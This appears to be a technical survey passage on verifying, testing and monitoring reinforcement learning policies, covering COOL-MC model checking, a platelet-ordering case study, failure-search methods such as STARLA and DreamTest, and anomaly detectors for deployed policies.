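A proof about an extracted tree rarely covers the network it came from. COOL-MC, which Gross and three co-authors introduced in 2022, checks the network itself, without a tree. It runs the network on every state the policy can reach in a model of the task, builds a Markov chain from the actions the network chooses, and computes probabilities from that chain. VERINTER, which measures how pruning affects safety, builds its chains the same way.

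### From network to Markov chain

The user supplies an MDP, a trained policy and a property to check. COOL-MC then builds the induced Markov chain:

1. Start at the initial state.
2. Run the network on this state to get its action. If that action is unavailable, take the first available one in alphabetical order.
3. Look up which states can follow this action, and add only those to the chain, with their probabilities.
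4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every new state until no more appear.
5. Pass the finished chain to Storm, a model checker, which computes the probability that the property holds.

In the earlier four-state example, action A leads to the goal with probability 0.3 and otherwise to a middle state, from which the agent reaches the goal with probability 0.8. If the network picks A, the chain does not include the transitions for action B.

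Storm then works backwards from the goal. If x_s is the probability of reaching the goal from state s,

$$x_s = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, x_{s'}$$

with x = 1 at the goal and x = 0 at failure. This gives 0.8 for the middle state and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86 for the start. Action B leads to the middle state with probability 0.4, so a policy that picks it reaches the goal with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. In chains with loops, the equations depend on each other, and Storm solves them together numerically.

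COOL-MC uses only the network's outputs, so extra layers and units slow down computing each output but do not make the chain harder to check. The size of the task matters much more. In the taxi task, the policy reached only 252 of the model's 8,576 states. In a task where an agent avoids two moving obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid, it reached 1,000,000 of 1,077,628, probably because the obstacles can end up almost anywhere whatever the agent does. Fixing the agent's actions still cut the number of transitions from 119 million to 29 million, and Storm could check this chain on a laptop that had run out of memory on the full model. Building the chain took 52 minutes and checking it took four, but a 12 × 12 grid was too large.

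### "Eventually" and "until"

Users write properties in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), where the operator ◊ ("eventually") means that something happens at some point in a run. For example, P≤0.01(◊ collision) requires that the probability of a robot ever colliding be at most 0.01, which a robot could easily satisfy by never moving.

The formula P≥0.99(¬collision U goal), where U means "until", requires a probability of at least 0.99 that the robot reaches its goal without colliding on the way. This is stricter than a reward function that penalises collisions, because training may accept a few more collisions in exchange for faster progress.

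A query without a threshold returns the probability itself. In the four-state chain under action A, P(◊ goal) is 0.86. P(¬middle U goal) is 0.3, because only runs that go straight to the goal satisfy the formula. Users can also limit the number of steps, as in ◊≤200, or compute the expected number of steps until something first happens.

### Explanations as part of a query

Queries refer to labels on states, such as "Friday" or "stock empty". COOL-MC can also label each state with the action the policy takes there, or with the input with the highest permutation importance.

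Gross gives examples from a policy that orders blood platelets. One query, P(◊≤10 imp_x1), computes the probability that, within ten steps, the policy reaches a state where the amount of its oldest stock is the most important input. This extends explanations of single decisions to whole runs of the policy.

Gross also suggests the query P(◊(friday ∧ ¬imp_d)) to detect whether the policy ignores the day of the week on Fridays, just before a weekend without orders. This overstates what the query can detect, because it also counts Friday states where the day is a close second in importance.

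### Ordering platelets

The platelet study appeared in March 2026. Platelets last about five days, so a blood bank has to order enough for its patients without letting too many expire. The model is based on a regional blood bank in the Netherlands. Its states record the day of the week, the number of platelet units at each of five ages and any pending order. The policy, a PPO network with three layers of 256 neurons, orders up to 30 units on weekdays and none at weekends.

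The full model has 1,684,220 states, of which the policy reaches about 5,200. Under the policy, the stock runs out within 200 steps (100 days, at two steps per day) with probability 2.9% and fills up with probability 1.1%. The full model was small enough for Storm to compute the lowest probabilities any policy could achieve, which were about 3 in 10 billion for running out and zero for filling up. The policy is therefore far from the safest possible, which its average reward does not show.

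Both events cover fewer cases than they seem to. Each order arrives in the same step that the model subtracts the day's demand, so a day when demand exceeds supply doesn't count as a stockout if a delivery follows. Units can also expire without the stock ever being full.

An "until" query gave a probability of 1.5% that the stock runs out without first dropping below five units. Gross concludes that about half of all stockouts come without warning, while the other half follow a gradual decline that would give staff time to act. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because the other half includes runs in which the stock dipped below five weeks earlier, recovered and then ran out suddenly. Five units is also a late warning, since average weekday demand is between five and eight units.

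Gross then cut each input in turn and rebuilt the chain. Without the input for the number of units with five days left, the probability of a stockout rose by 1,048%, to about 33%. Without the input for units with four days left, it rose by 883%. These increases are surprising, because a policy should order more when its input shows zero fresh units. One possible reason is how COOL-MC handles unavailable actions. If the policy chooses an order larger than the store can hold, COOL-MC may replace it with the alphabetically first option, which is probably to order nothing.

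Cutting the input for the pending order changed neither probability, although the labels mark it as the most important input in some states. These may include states where the model is processing demand and the policy has no real choice.

Gross also replaced every order of 14 units with an order of 6. The policy orders 14 units in 11.8% of the reachable states, but the replacement only lowered the probability of a stockout from 2.9% to 2.87%. The policy probably places these orders when there is already plenty of stock.

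Action labels can reveal behaviour that simulation would almost certainly miss. For example, the expected time before the policy first orders 19 units is about 400 million steps, or more than half a million years.

### Policies that choose at random

PPO policies output a probability for each action, but COOL-MC originally followed only the most likely one. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, instead keep every action with a probability above zero:

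$$\hat P(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a)$$

If a policy moves up with probability 0.3, and moving up leads to a particular state with probability 0.2, this route contributes 0.06 to the probability of reaching that state.

In a version of the game Crazy Climber, the probability of a collision was 0 when the policy always took its most likely action, and 1 when it sampled actions from its learned probabilities. The policy may still collide only rarely in the second case, because the query had no time limit and even a 1% chance of a collision per step adds up to over 99% in 500 steps. A query with a time limit would be more informative.

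Including every action also takes more computation. The Crazy Climber chain grew from 8,192 to 40,960 states, and the calculation took 22 minutes instead of two and a half. In every test, the chain for the random policy had as many states as the full model, so building only the reachable part did not make it smaller.

The platelet study treats its PPO policy as deterministic, so its results apply only if the blood bank always places the order with the highest probability under the policy.

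### Language models as policies

COOL-MC needs only an action for each state, so it can also check a language model. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) turns each state into a written prompt, extracts an action from the reply and fixes the random seed so that the same prompt always produces the same reply.

One task was Frozen Lake, a 4 × 4 grid of slippery ice with holes, where only a third of moves go in the intended direction. Four of the five language models fell into a hole with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a DQN policy. The fifth, Mistral 7B, never fell in, but it never reached the goal either, because its chain had only four states and the shortest route to the goal passes through seven. An "until" query for reaching the goal safely would have returned a probability of zero for Mistral.

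These models were small even for 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. Each result also applies only to a particular combination of model, prompt and seed. Speed was also a problem, as one model that reasons at length took over four hours to cover 17 states.

### Networks written by a language model

In November 2026, Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had language models write the weights of policy networks directly, without any training. This is possible because a few ReLU units can express an exact rule. For a whole-number fuel level f, the expression

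$$\mathrm{relu}(f-3) - \mathrm{relu}(f-4)$$

is 1 if f is at least 4, and 0 otherwise. Further units can combine such tests into rules like "if fuel is low and the taxi is at the gas station, refuel".

The language model receives the MDP, the property and the shape of the network, and writes all the weights. It can then correct the weights using a list of states where the network's action is not optimal. Finally, COOL-MC checks the property. If the property does not hold, COOL-MC returns the computed probability and examples of the network's decisions for another attempt.

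Two language models each wrote three networks for each of three tasks. All 18 networks achieved the highest possible probability of success at the first attempt. Two of the taxi networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of states, but their other choices didn't affect whether the taxi completed its two jobs. When Gross added a third job, four of the six taxi networks completed it with certainty and two never did.

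A stricter requirement was that, until the taxi had completed both jobs, it must never carry a passenger while it had less than four units of fuel. In one run, the first network met this requirement with probability 1. Corrections then raised its share of optimal actions from 37.9% to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. One round of feedback from the model checker restored it to 1. Agreement with optimal actions is therefore an unreliable guide to safety, just as fidelity is an unreliable guide to return.

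The networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 units, and the largest model had 16,496 states. Storm can compute the optimal actions for tasks of this size directly, so solving them doesn't require a language model. The experiment is more useful as a test of whether a model checker can guide this kind of editing.

### What the method requires

As with any model checking, the results depend on an accurate model of the environment. The platelet model uses demand figures from one region and caps daily demand at 20 units, which excludes the largest surges, so its probabilities may be wrong for another hospital.

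The states and actions must also be discrete. Platelet orders already are, but an engineer would have to divide cart-pole's positions and angles into ranges, and the result would apply only to that simplified version.

The policy must choose its action from the current state alone. For a policy with memory, the chain would also have to track the memory's contents. Tracking them might be practical for the small finite-state machines that Koul and colleagues extracted from recurrent networks, but the result would apply to the machine and not necessarily to the original network.

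Finally, the reachable states must fit in the computer's memory. Finer measurements or more inputs can quickly multiply the number of these states, even if the policy reaches only a small part of the full model.

### Explanations with a guarantee

Model checking computes how likely a failure is, but not which inputs forced a particular action. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, define an explanation as a set of inputs E that guarantees the action. If those inputs keep their current values v, the policy chooses the same action whatever the other inputs are:

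$$\forall x:\ \Bigl(\bigwedge_{i \in E} x_i = v_i\Bigr) \Rightarrow \pi(x) = \pi(v)$$

Suppose a car brakes if an obstacle is near or if the car is going fast on a wet road. When all three conditions hold, "obstacle near" explains the braking, and so does "fast and wet". Both explanations are minimal, because neither guarantees braking if any part of it is removed, but only the first is the smallest possible.

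To find a minimal explanation, a program starts with every input fixed and frees them one at a time. Each time, a network verifier searches for values of the free inputs that would change the action. If it finds any, the program fixes the input it just freed again. The explanation depends on the order in which the program frees the inputs. If it frees "obstacle near" first, the explanation is "fast and wet".

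Bassan and colleagues extended this to whole sequences of actions. Checking every step in one query is slow because it requires a copy of the network for each step. Their incremental method explains one step at a time and uses the rules for how states can change. For example, a target that never moves has to be fixed only once. A slower method finds the smallest explanation by collecting sets of inputs that could change an action, then choosing the fewest inputs that include at least one from each set.

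They tested these methods on sequences of up to 14 moves in a grid with obstacles:

| Method | Average time | Average inputs fixed | Sequences solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps in one query | 304 s | 33 | 98% |
| Each step separately | 1 s | 34 | 99.9% |
| Incremental | 1 s | 18 | 99.7% |
| Smallest possible | 39 s | 7 | 99.7% |

In one case, five input values across eight steps were enough to guarantee all eight moves. For a wheeled robot, the incremental method took 764 seconds, compared with 1,084 for a single query. The networks were tiny, with two layers of 8 units for the grid and 32 for the robot.

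Bassan and colleagues also used SHAP and LIME, another attribution method, to select the same number of inputs. The selected inputs often failed to guarantee the actions, especially over longer sequences. This is a demanding test for methods that only estimate how much each input contributes. The guarantee also has to hold for combinations of inputs that may never occur, which can make an explanation longer than necessary in practice.

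Later methods are designed for larger networks. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) finds minimal explanations on a simplified network and then refines them. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many inputs at once. Inputs that are safe to free individually may not be safe to free together. For example, if a car brakes when either of two speed sensors reads high, and both do, either reading can vary without changing the decision, but not both. FAME therefore calculates a limit on the combined effect of the inputs it frees. It works on a fairly large image classifier, though the limits are cautious, so an explanation may include unnecessary inputs. Boumazouza and colleagues did not test it on policies.

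In *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026) instead extract exact conditions from the network. For a given state, their method records which ReLU units are active. As long as that pattern stays the same, the network is a linear formula, so the method can list the inequalities that guarantee both the pattern and the chosen action. It then deletes any inequality that the others imply. To explain why the policy did not choose another action, it searches neighbouring patterns until it finds one where the policy chooses that action.

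Analyzing the network itself avoids the errors of a surrogate, but the search can take a very long time in a network with many units. Each inequality can also combine all the inputs in a weighted sum, which makes even an exact explanation hard to read.

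## Searching for failures and testing robustness

COOL-MC runs the network on every state the policy can reach, including many where no action could make an accident more likely. A tester can avoid much of this work by concentrating on states where a wrong action does lasting damage. Without a model of the task, the tester has to search for failures in a simulator. Several methods use explanations or predictions to choose which situations to try first.

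### Testing only the choices that matter

Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, describe a method called importance-driven testing. It needs an MDP, a deterministic policy and a safety requirement with a threshold, such as "avoid the lava with probability at least 0.95". It works as follows:

1. For every state, compute the highest and lowest probability of staying safe that any policy could have from there. These are the best-case and worst-case estimates.
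2. Mark a state as safe if its worst case meets the threshold, and as unsafe if its best case falls short.
3. Rank the states by how much a single choice can change the best case.
4. Run the policy in the top-ranked states, and delete the actions it doesn't choose there from the model.
5. Repeat with the smaller model until the two estimates nearly agree in every state.

The importance of a state in step 3 is

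$$\text{rank}(s) = \max_{a,a'} \bigl[e_{\text{opt}}(s,a) - e_{\text{opt}}(s,a')\bigr]$$

where e_opt(s, a) is the best-case probability of staying safe after taking action a in state s.

In the four-state example used for COOL-MC, the start state has a best case of 0.86 (action A) and a worst case of 0.32 (action B), so its importance is 0.54. The middle state has only one action, so both its estimates are 0.8 and its importance is zero. With a threshold of 0.75, the middle state is safe without any query, and one query shows whether the start state is safe. With a threshold of 0.3, the start state needs no query either, because its worst case is above the threshold.

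The method can prove safety without querying every state because its worst case is the lowest probability of staying safe among all policies that match the choices seen so far. The tested policy is one of these, so its own probability can't be lower, whatever it does in the remaining states.

Ranking by the best case directs queries towards mistakes that later actions cannot undo. An agent two steps from the lava can still turn round, so its choice there has little importance at first. If a query shows that the policy walks into the lava from the next cell, that cell's best case drops, and any choice that leads there becomes important in the next round. The known unsafe region grows outwards in this way until it includes every state from which the policy is unsafe.

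### From a small grid to Atari Skiing

Pranger and colleagues first tested a DQN policy on a 7 × 7 grid where slippery tiles surround a patch of lava. The agent can face four ways, which makes 196 states. The method needed only 33 queries to classify all of them, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. When they queried states in random order, they had to query almost all of them. A second policy, trained from random starting states instead of a fixed one, passed the test in every state from which the agent could stay safe.

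In the next task, a drone had to avoid buildings and stay within bounds with probability at least 0.95. The task had 25,517 states and five policies, one for each level of wind noise. At the three lowest levels, the policies were safe wherever safety was possible. At the two highest levels, the method found 15 and 775 states in which the policy was unsafe but a safer choice existed, although these policies had been designed for safety. Ranking the states cut the running time from 30 minutes to less than five at the lowest noise level, but only from 67 to 40 at the highest.

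The drone would be at risk in any of the 775 states, but this count does not measure how often it reaches them. COOL-MC covers only the states a policy reaches from its starting state, which gives less information about unusual situations but requires less memory. Importance-driven testing needs the whole model from the beginning.

For Atari Skiing, with about 2.2 million states, testing every important state was too slow. Pranger and colleagues therefore grouped similar important states into clusters and ran the policy from 20% of the states in each. They marked a whole cluster as unsafe if any run ended in a collision, and as safe otherwise. With about 25 states per cluster, this cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five, although the total time fell only from 127 to 86 minutes. Larger clusters saved less, because one collision marked more states as unsafe and led to more testing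 around them. The policy avoided collisions unless it started too close to an obstacle.

Clustering removes the guarantee. If two states in a cluster of 25 are unsafe, a random sample of five has a 63% chance of missing both. The method then treats the whole cluster as safe, which can make the estimates for earlier states too optimistic.

### Searching for faulty episodes with STARLA

In *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) present STARLA, a method that searches for faulty episodes, in which the agent breaks a safety requirement. It uses a simulator, training records and the policy's Q-values, but no model of the task. In cart-pole, they count an episode as faulty if the cart runs off the track, but not if the pole falls.

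STARLA first groups states with similar Q-values. It divides each Q-value by a chosen width d, rounds the result up, and puts two states in the same group if their rounded numbers match for every action. With d = 1, Q-values of 10.2 and 10.9 count as equal, but 11.1 does not. This reduced about 250,000 cart-pole states to 1,035 groups. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then learned to predict whether an episode was faulty from the groups it passed through. It was right 97% of the time with d = 1, but only 63% with d = 0.005 and 77% with d = 100. When d is very small, the groups rarely recur in other episodes, and when it is very large, they mix safe and dangerous states.

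The search itself is a genetic algorithm:

1. Start with a collection of ordinary episodes, 1,500 in the cart-pole experiment.
2. Select episodes with a low return, a high predicted chance of a fault, or many decisions in which the policy barely preferred its chosen action to the next best.
3. Find pairs of episodes that pass through the same group of states, and swap their endings.
4. Occasionally change a state slightly, such as the angle of the pole, and let the policy continue from there.
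5. After up to ten rounds, run the resulting episodes to check which ones fail.

A swapped ending doesn't always fit the episode it is added to. If the policy departs from the planned episode in step 5, STARLA replaces the policy's observation with the planned state, and discards the episode if the policy still acts differently. Some of the failures may therefore happen only when the policy observes the wrong state. Zolfagharian and colleagues compare this to sensor noise, and report that 94% of the replaced cart-pole states were within a cosine distance of 0.25 of the planned ones. But cosine distance ignores scale, so the distance would be zero even between a state and one with every value doubled.

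STARLA found an average of 2,367 faulty cart-pole episodes, compared with 1,789 for random testing with the same number of runs. When the initial 1,500 episodes counted towards the budget, STARLA found 2,861 and random testing found 2,291. In a version of Mountain Car where the car must not cross the left edge, STARLA's advantage was 11% to 20%. But the tested policies were weak. Random testing produced a fault in about a third of cart-pole runs, so the results are limited evidence of how well STARLA finds rare failures.

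Zolfagharian and colleagues also trained decision trees to tell faulty episodes from others. For cart-pole, the median precision and recall were both about 99%, so nearly all the episodes a tree marked as faulty were faulty, and it missed very few. One rule predicts a fault if an episode visits two particular groups of states but never a third. In the first two groups, the cart is near the right edge and the pole leans far to the right, so the policy has to push right to keep the pole from falling, and the cart runs off the track. In the third, the cart has more room and the pole leans only slightly, so the policy can still recover.

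An engineer could use such a rule to trigger a warning, but the warning might come too late, because the cart is already near the edge by then. The high accuracy may also be partly misleading, because the faulty episodes came from the search and the others from ordinary runs. The trees may have learned some differences between these two sources.

### Starting with the hardest cases

Looking for low returns is a poor way to find failures when a policy almost always succeeds. In cart-pole, for example, every successful 500-step episode has the same return, however close the pole came to falling. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* instead relies on a person's judgement of which starting conditions are hardest. Its method, PRT, tests those conditions first and spreads the remaining tests as evenly as possible.

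PRT tends to pick inputs that are far from any earlier test. Suppose an input ranges from 0 to 1 and the earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. PRT is most likely to pick a value close to 1, because 1 is 0.3 from the nearest earlier test, while the midpoint of the widest gap, 0.5, is only 0.2 from its nearest neighbours. This rule favours extreme values, which suits cart-pole because a cart that starts far from the centre and moves quickly is hard to control. In Mountain Car, the hardest start is at the bottom of the valley with no speed, so the researchers adjusted the method to favour middle values.

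The tested policies failed in fewer than 0.25% of random tests. Each method was judged by how many tests it needed to find a first failure, averaged over 20 attempts. MDPFuzz, one of the methods compared, creates new tests by altering earlier ones, guided by the return.

| Task | PRT | Random testing | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 63 | 492 | 2,341 |
| LunarLander | 70 | 533 | 616 |
| Mountain Car | 444 | 2,177 | 96 |
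| Humanoid | 525 | 1,261 | 1,268 |

MDPFuzz did best on Mountain Car, where low returns surround the failures and guide the search towards them. PRT searched slightly the wrong place, because the failures were some way from the bottom of the valley. But the count of 96 excludes 2,000 preparatory runs, and PRT still took less total time. On Humanoid, PRT's lead over two other methods was not statistically significant.

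PRT doesn't use any explanation of the policy. This makes it a useful baseline for methods that do, because a complicated search isn't worth the effort if common sense about the task is enough to find failures sooner.

### Predicting failures from imagined episodes

DreamTest learns from the training records instead of a person's judgement. It trains a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe and do next, and whether the episode will end in failure. Given a configuration c, such as a road layout, it generates K imagined episodes and computes a failure score:

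$$s(c) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_t P_k(\text{episode ends at } t)\,\hat y_{k,t}$$

where ŷ is the predicted chance of failure at step t. Only the most promising configurations go to the real simulator.

One of *DreamTest*'s two objections to earlier evaluations is that training records are out of date, because the final policy may succeed where an earlier version failed. When the researchers reran 4,547 parking configurations with the final policy, the failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%. For DonkeyCar, a simulated car that drives from camera images, 10% of the outcomes changed.

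The other objection is that searches often start from known failures and can find them again. In one DonkeyCar experiment, 33 of the 37 failures found in an average run were exact repeats. The researchers therefore counted only failures whose configurations didn't match a recorded failure. Even a slight change to a road can make a failure count as new, so they also grouped the failures by behaviour. DreamTest usually covered more groups than the competing methods.

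The best version of DreamTest found an average of 14.5 new failures in 50 parking tests, compared with 11.2 for the best alternative. The figures were 12.2 and 6.8 for DonkeyCar, and 21.5 and 17.6 for Humanoid, although the Humanoid difference was not statistically significant. These policies failed much more often than those in the PRT study, so the results don't show which method is better at finding rare failures.

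One of the searches uses saliency to find which parts of a known failure's configuration most affect the failure predictor's score, then changes those parts to raise the score. Because the saliency explains the failure predictor, it can show which road features raise the predicted risk of a crash, but not which inputs the driving policy uses.

Saliency-guided search found 14.5 new failures for parking, compared with 6.6 from scoring 3,000 random configurations and testing those with the highest scores. For DonkeyCar, it found only 4.7, compared with 12.2 from the random configurations. It also took 30 to 40 hours instead of about half an hour, because many of its changes produced invalid roads.

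### Changed inputs and changed environments

A robust policy keeps working when its observations are wrong or when the task itself changes. For a driving policy, a faulty speed sensor produces wrong observations, while an icy road changes the task because the car responds differently to the same steering and braking. Bastani and colleagues computed robustness distances for their Pong decision trees, but these distances cover only wrong observations, and only one decision at a time.

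An explanation can suggest which changes to the environment to test. For example, Marton and colleagues moved the goal after reading their agent's decision tree. For a driving policy, a tester might try sharper bends. DreamTest still predicted failures more accurately than five other predictors on the 20% of roads with the most total curvature, so it can help find failures on difficult roads as well as typical ones.

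Attributions can help test how a policy handles wrong observations by showing which inputs to disturb. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses gradients to find the most influential inputs and mainly changes those. This attack reduced long-term performance more than earlier attacks did.

A tester also has to disturb randomly chosen inputs by the same amount, to check whether choosing inputs by the explanation does more damage than choosing them at random. Hiding any input of Engelhardt and colleagues' Hopper policy was disastrous, so hiding only the top-ranked one would have seemed to confirm the SHAP ranking. In Swimmer, however, hiding high-ranked inputs generally did more damage than hiding low-ranked ones.

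A tester can also disturb the actions at particular moments. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures the damage as

$$c(t,n) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[R]$$

where R is the discounted return from step t onwards, and π′(t, n) is a policy that acts at random for n steps from step t and otherwise follows π. For the tipping cart-pole described at the beginning, one random action costs 149 steps on average if later rewards aren't discounted. When the pole is upright, one random action costs nothing, but a long run of them could still topple it.

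The Pong tests compared EDGE and StateMask with other explanation methods. Comparing c(t, n) at the top-ranked steps with its average over all steps would show how much better a ranking is than chance. Pouget and colleagues made a similar comparison, but restored decisions instead of disturbing them. In cart-pole, their ranking needed about half as many states as a random order.

Attackers may not need access to the policy they target. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) trains a detector on recorded episodes, then disturbs a policy's actions in the 30 states that the detector ranks highest. The experiments include policies whose episodes were not used to train the detector.

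### Rules that a policy has only partly learned

*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) uses an explanation of a policy to find and correct its mistakes. The method, LEGIBLE, first extracts rules from recorded episodes, using LIME to favour the inputs that most affect the policy's choices. One rule in Pac-Man is that the agent avoids going north when there is a wall to the north.

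An engineer then specifies how the rule should carry over to related situations. Rotating the Pac-Man rule by 90 degrees gives "avoid going east when there is a wall to the east", and two more rotations give rules for south and west. LEGIBLE runs the policy again but forces it to obey all four rules. If the return rises significantly, the policy has probably learned the rule for some directions but not for others.

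In six Pac-Man levels, 8% to 16% of LEGIBLE's rule sets revealed a weakness of this kind. Random rules did so in at most 4% of tests, and randomly forcing or blocking actions did so in at most 2%. But random rules did better than LEGIBLE in three of the five driving tasks. On the standard motorway task, for example, they revealed a weakness in 14% of tests, compared with 5% for LEGIBLE. The significance threshold was 5%, so chance alone could explain LEGIBLE's result on that task.

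Improvements from random rules are harder to explain than improvements from LEGIBLE's rule sets, because an engineer can trace the latter to a particular rule and its rotations. In one Pac-Man level, the policy had learned to avoid walls in some directions only when several unrelated conditions also held.

Tappler and colleagues then combined the helpful rules, keeping each new set only if it raised the average return. They compared the result with the original policies and with policies that had trained for twice as long:

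| Task | Original return | Trained twice as long | Original with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, small level | 1,024 | 1,018 | 1,269 |
| Pac-Man, full-size level | 1,591 | 1,552 | 2,014 |
| Motorway | 41.7 | 68.9 | 110.4 |
| Motorway, faster version | 48.1 | 74.3 | 193.8 |
| Merging | 23.8 | 25.6 | 28.7 |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Roundabout | 361 | 499 | 777 |

The rules helped more than extra training in every task, though only slightly at the intersection. This is partly because they add information the policy lacked, namely that the four directions in Pac-Man are equivalent and that one nearby car matters in the same way as another. The rules don't change the network, so the software has to keep enforcing them while the policy runs. A higher return doesn't prove that the policy is safer.

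### Retraining on the failures

Testing is most useful when engineers can fix the failures it finds, but many studies only list them. Zolfagharian and colleagues suggested retraining policies on STARLA's faulty episodes but did not try it. The DreamTest paper predicts that a more varied set of failures would help with retraining, but it does not test this either.

Other studies did retrain their policies. Including the gradient-based attack on influential inputs in training made policies more robust. *RICE* restarts training from a mix of ordinary starting states and critical ones, and it improved policies more than the other refinement methods in its experiments. Cheng and colleagues also used StateMask's explanations to patch errors in policies.

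A policy can improve after retraining simply because it has trained for longer. In the VESPA experiments on Mountain Car, for example, most of the gain did not depend on the verifier's counterexamples. Retraining can also introduce new failures, so the tester has to search for failures again after each repair, not just rerun the cases that failed earlier.

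## Detecting unfamiliar states and unusual decisions

After deployment, a policy may encounter situations that were not in its training or tests. Engineers can run a monitor alongside it to raise an alarm when something looks unusual, so that a person or a simpler backup controller can take over. The state, the action or the reasons behind the action may be unusual, and each needs a different detector.

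### Unusual states, actions and reasons

An out-of-distribution state is unlike those the policy met in training. For a good cart-pole policy, a pole at 10 degrees and falling may be such a state. A policy can also take an unusual action in a familiar state. For example, it might push left when the pole is tipping right, although it has nearly always pushed right before. Or it might push right as usual, but with most of the attribution on the cart's position instead of the pole's angular velocity.

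A policy's past performance may be a poor guide to how it will perform in an unfamiliar state, but such a state can be harmless. If a driving policy ignores the colour of other cars, the first purple car it encounters can't affect its steering. A familiar state can also be unsafe, because a policy can encounter thousands of falls in training without learning to recover from one.

An unusual action is most dangerous in a critical state. But a deterministic policy without memory always takes the same action in the same state. An unusual action in a seemingly familiar state can therefore happen only if the policy chooses at random, the state differs slightly from the familiar one, or there is a fault between the policy and the motors.

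Unusual reasons for a decision are the weakest warning, because the action may still be correct. They are mainly useful as a hint that the policy relies on a wrong input.

Ignoring alarms in states where all the actions have similar Q-values is risky, because the network's Q-values are likely to be least accurate in unfamiliar states.

### Distance and clusters inside the network

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, look for unfamiliar states in the policy network's last hidden layer. The outputs of this layer, written f(s), are the features from which the network chooses its action. The method works as follows:

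1. Run the policy, record the features of each state, and sort them by the action the policy took.
2. Compress the features to a smaller set of numbers.
3. For each action c, compute the average μ_c and the covariance matrix Σ_c, which describes how the features vary together.
4. For a new state, compute its distance from the nearest of these groups:

$$M(s) = \min_c\, (f(s)-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma_c^{-1}\, (f(s)-\mu_c)$$

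5. Raise an alarm if M(s) is above a threshold.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a state is from the average, taking into account how much each feature normally varies. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A state that differs from the average by 1 unit in only the first feature has a squared distance of 1, while the same difference in only the second gives 100. If the features follow a bell curve, a threshold of 9.2 on the squared distance gives a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Real features may not, so an engineer should check the rate on ordinary episodes.

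Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Atari games with random noise, deliberate attacks, and screens from other games. When some of the recorded states were already corrupted, a version that ignores extreme values when estimating the averages did as well as or better than the standard version. Screens from other games are fairly easy to detect, though. The features may also leave out whatever makes a state unusual, because the network learned them only to choose actions. For example, a driving network that never learned to represent fog could give a foggy road the same features as a clear one.

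*Utilizing Explainability Techniques for Reinforcement Learning Model Assurance* (Tapley, Gatesman and colleagues, 2023) presents ARLIN, a software toolkit that runs a policy, records the policy's internal data at every step, and groups similar steps with a standard clustering algorithm. For each cluster, ARLIN then computes the average reward, the average return the network expected, and the policy's confidence (the probability of its preferred action).

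In a LunarLander policy, two clusters at the ends of episodes had low rewards. In one, the network also predicted a low return, and the images showed hard landings. In the other, the network predicted a high return, so Tapley and colleagues call this an unexpected failure. The second cluster is more worrying because a monitor relying on the network's estimates would give no warning. Low confidence is harder to interpret because it can mean that the policy had little training in a state, that the state is difficult, or that the choice of action makes no difference.

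ARLIN is a tool for inspecting a policy before deployment, and Tapley and colleagues do not report detection rates. Its clusters contain only states that the policy reached, so even the unexpected failures are familiar states in this sense. To use the clusters to detect unfamiliar states, an engineer would also need to set a distance limit, because an algorithm such as K-means assigns every new state to a cluster, however far away it is.

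### Comparison with past examples

Sun, Hüyük and colleagues (2023), in *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a controller that chooses only actions it can support with recorded cases. In medicine, for instance, a doctor could look up the earlier patients behind a recommended treatment. The controller works as follows:

1. Train a network on the records to predict the outcome of an action from the current observation, the action and the history. The network first turns these into a list of numbers b, and the prediction is a linear function of b.
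2. At each decision, sample a number of possible actions and compute b for each.
3. For each action, find a small set of past cases that surrounds b, and express b as a weighted average of them.
4. If no weighted average matches b exactly, use the closest one and record the remaining distance, called the residual.
5. Discard actions whose residual is above a threshold, and choose the action with the best predicted outcome from the rest.

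Suppose two past cases lie at (1, 0) and (3, 0), with outcomes of 10 and 20. An action at (1.5, 0) is 75% of the first case and 25% of the second, so its predicted outcome is 12.5. An action at (2, 1) has a residual of 1, which is its distance from the closest weighted average of the two cases, (2, 0).

Since b depends on the action as well as the state, this method can reject an unusual action in a familiar state. Sun and colleagues also prove that replacing b with the closest weighted average changes the network's prediction by at most the residual times a constant. This limits only the error from the replacement, so the network's original prediction can still be wrong. A small residual also doesn't guarantee that any past case is similar, since b may lie midway between two very different ones. The method reduces this risk by choosing the set of cases that surrounds b most tightly.

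### Prediction error of a dynamics model

A worn motor can change how a robot moves while every individual state still looks normal. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a semantic anomaly, as opposed to a sensory anomaly, which affects only the observations. To detect it, an engineer can train a model on normal episodes to predict the next state from the current state and action, then compare its predictions with the actual next states.

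PEDM, a widely used detector of this kind, trains several networks that each predict a range of possible next states. It draws samples from all of them and scores each step by the closest one:

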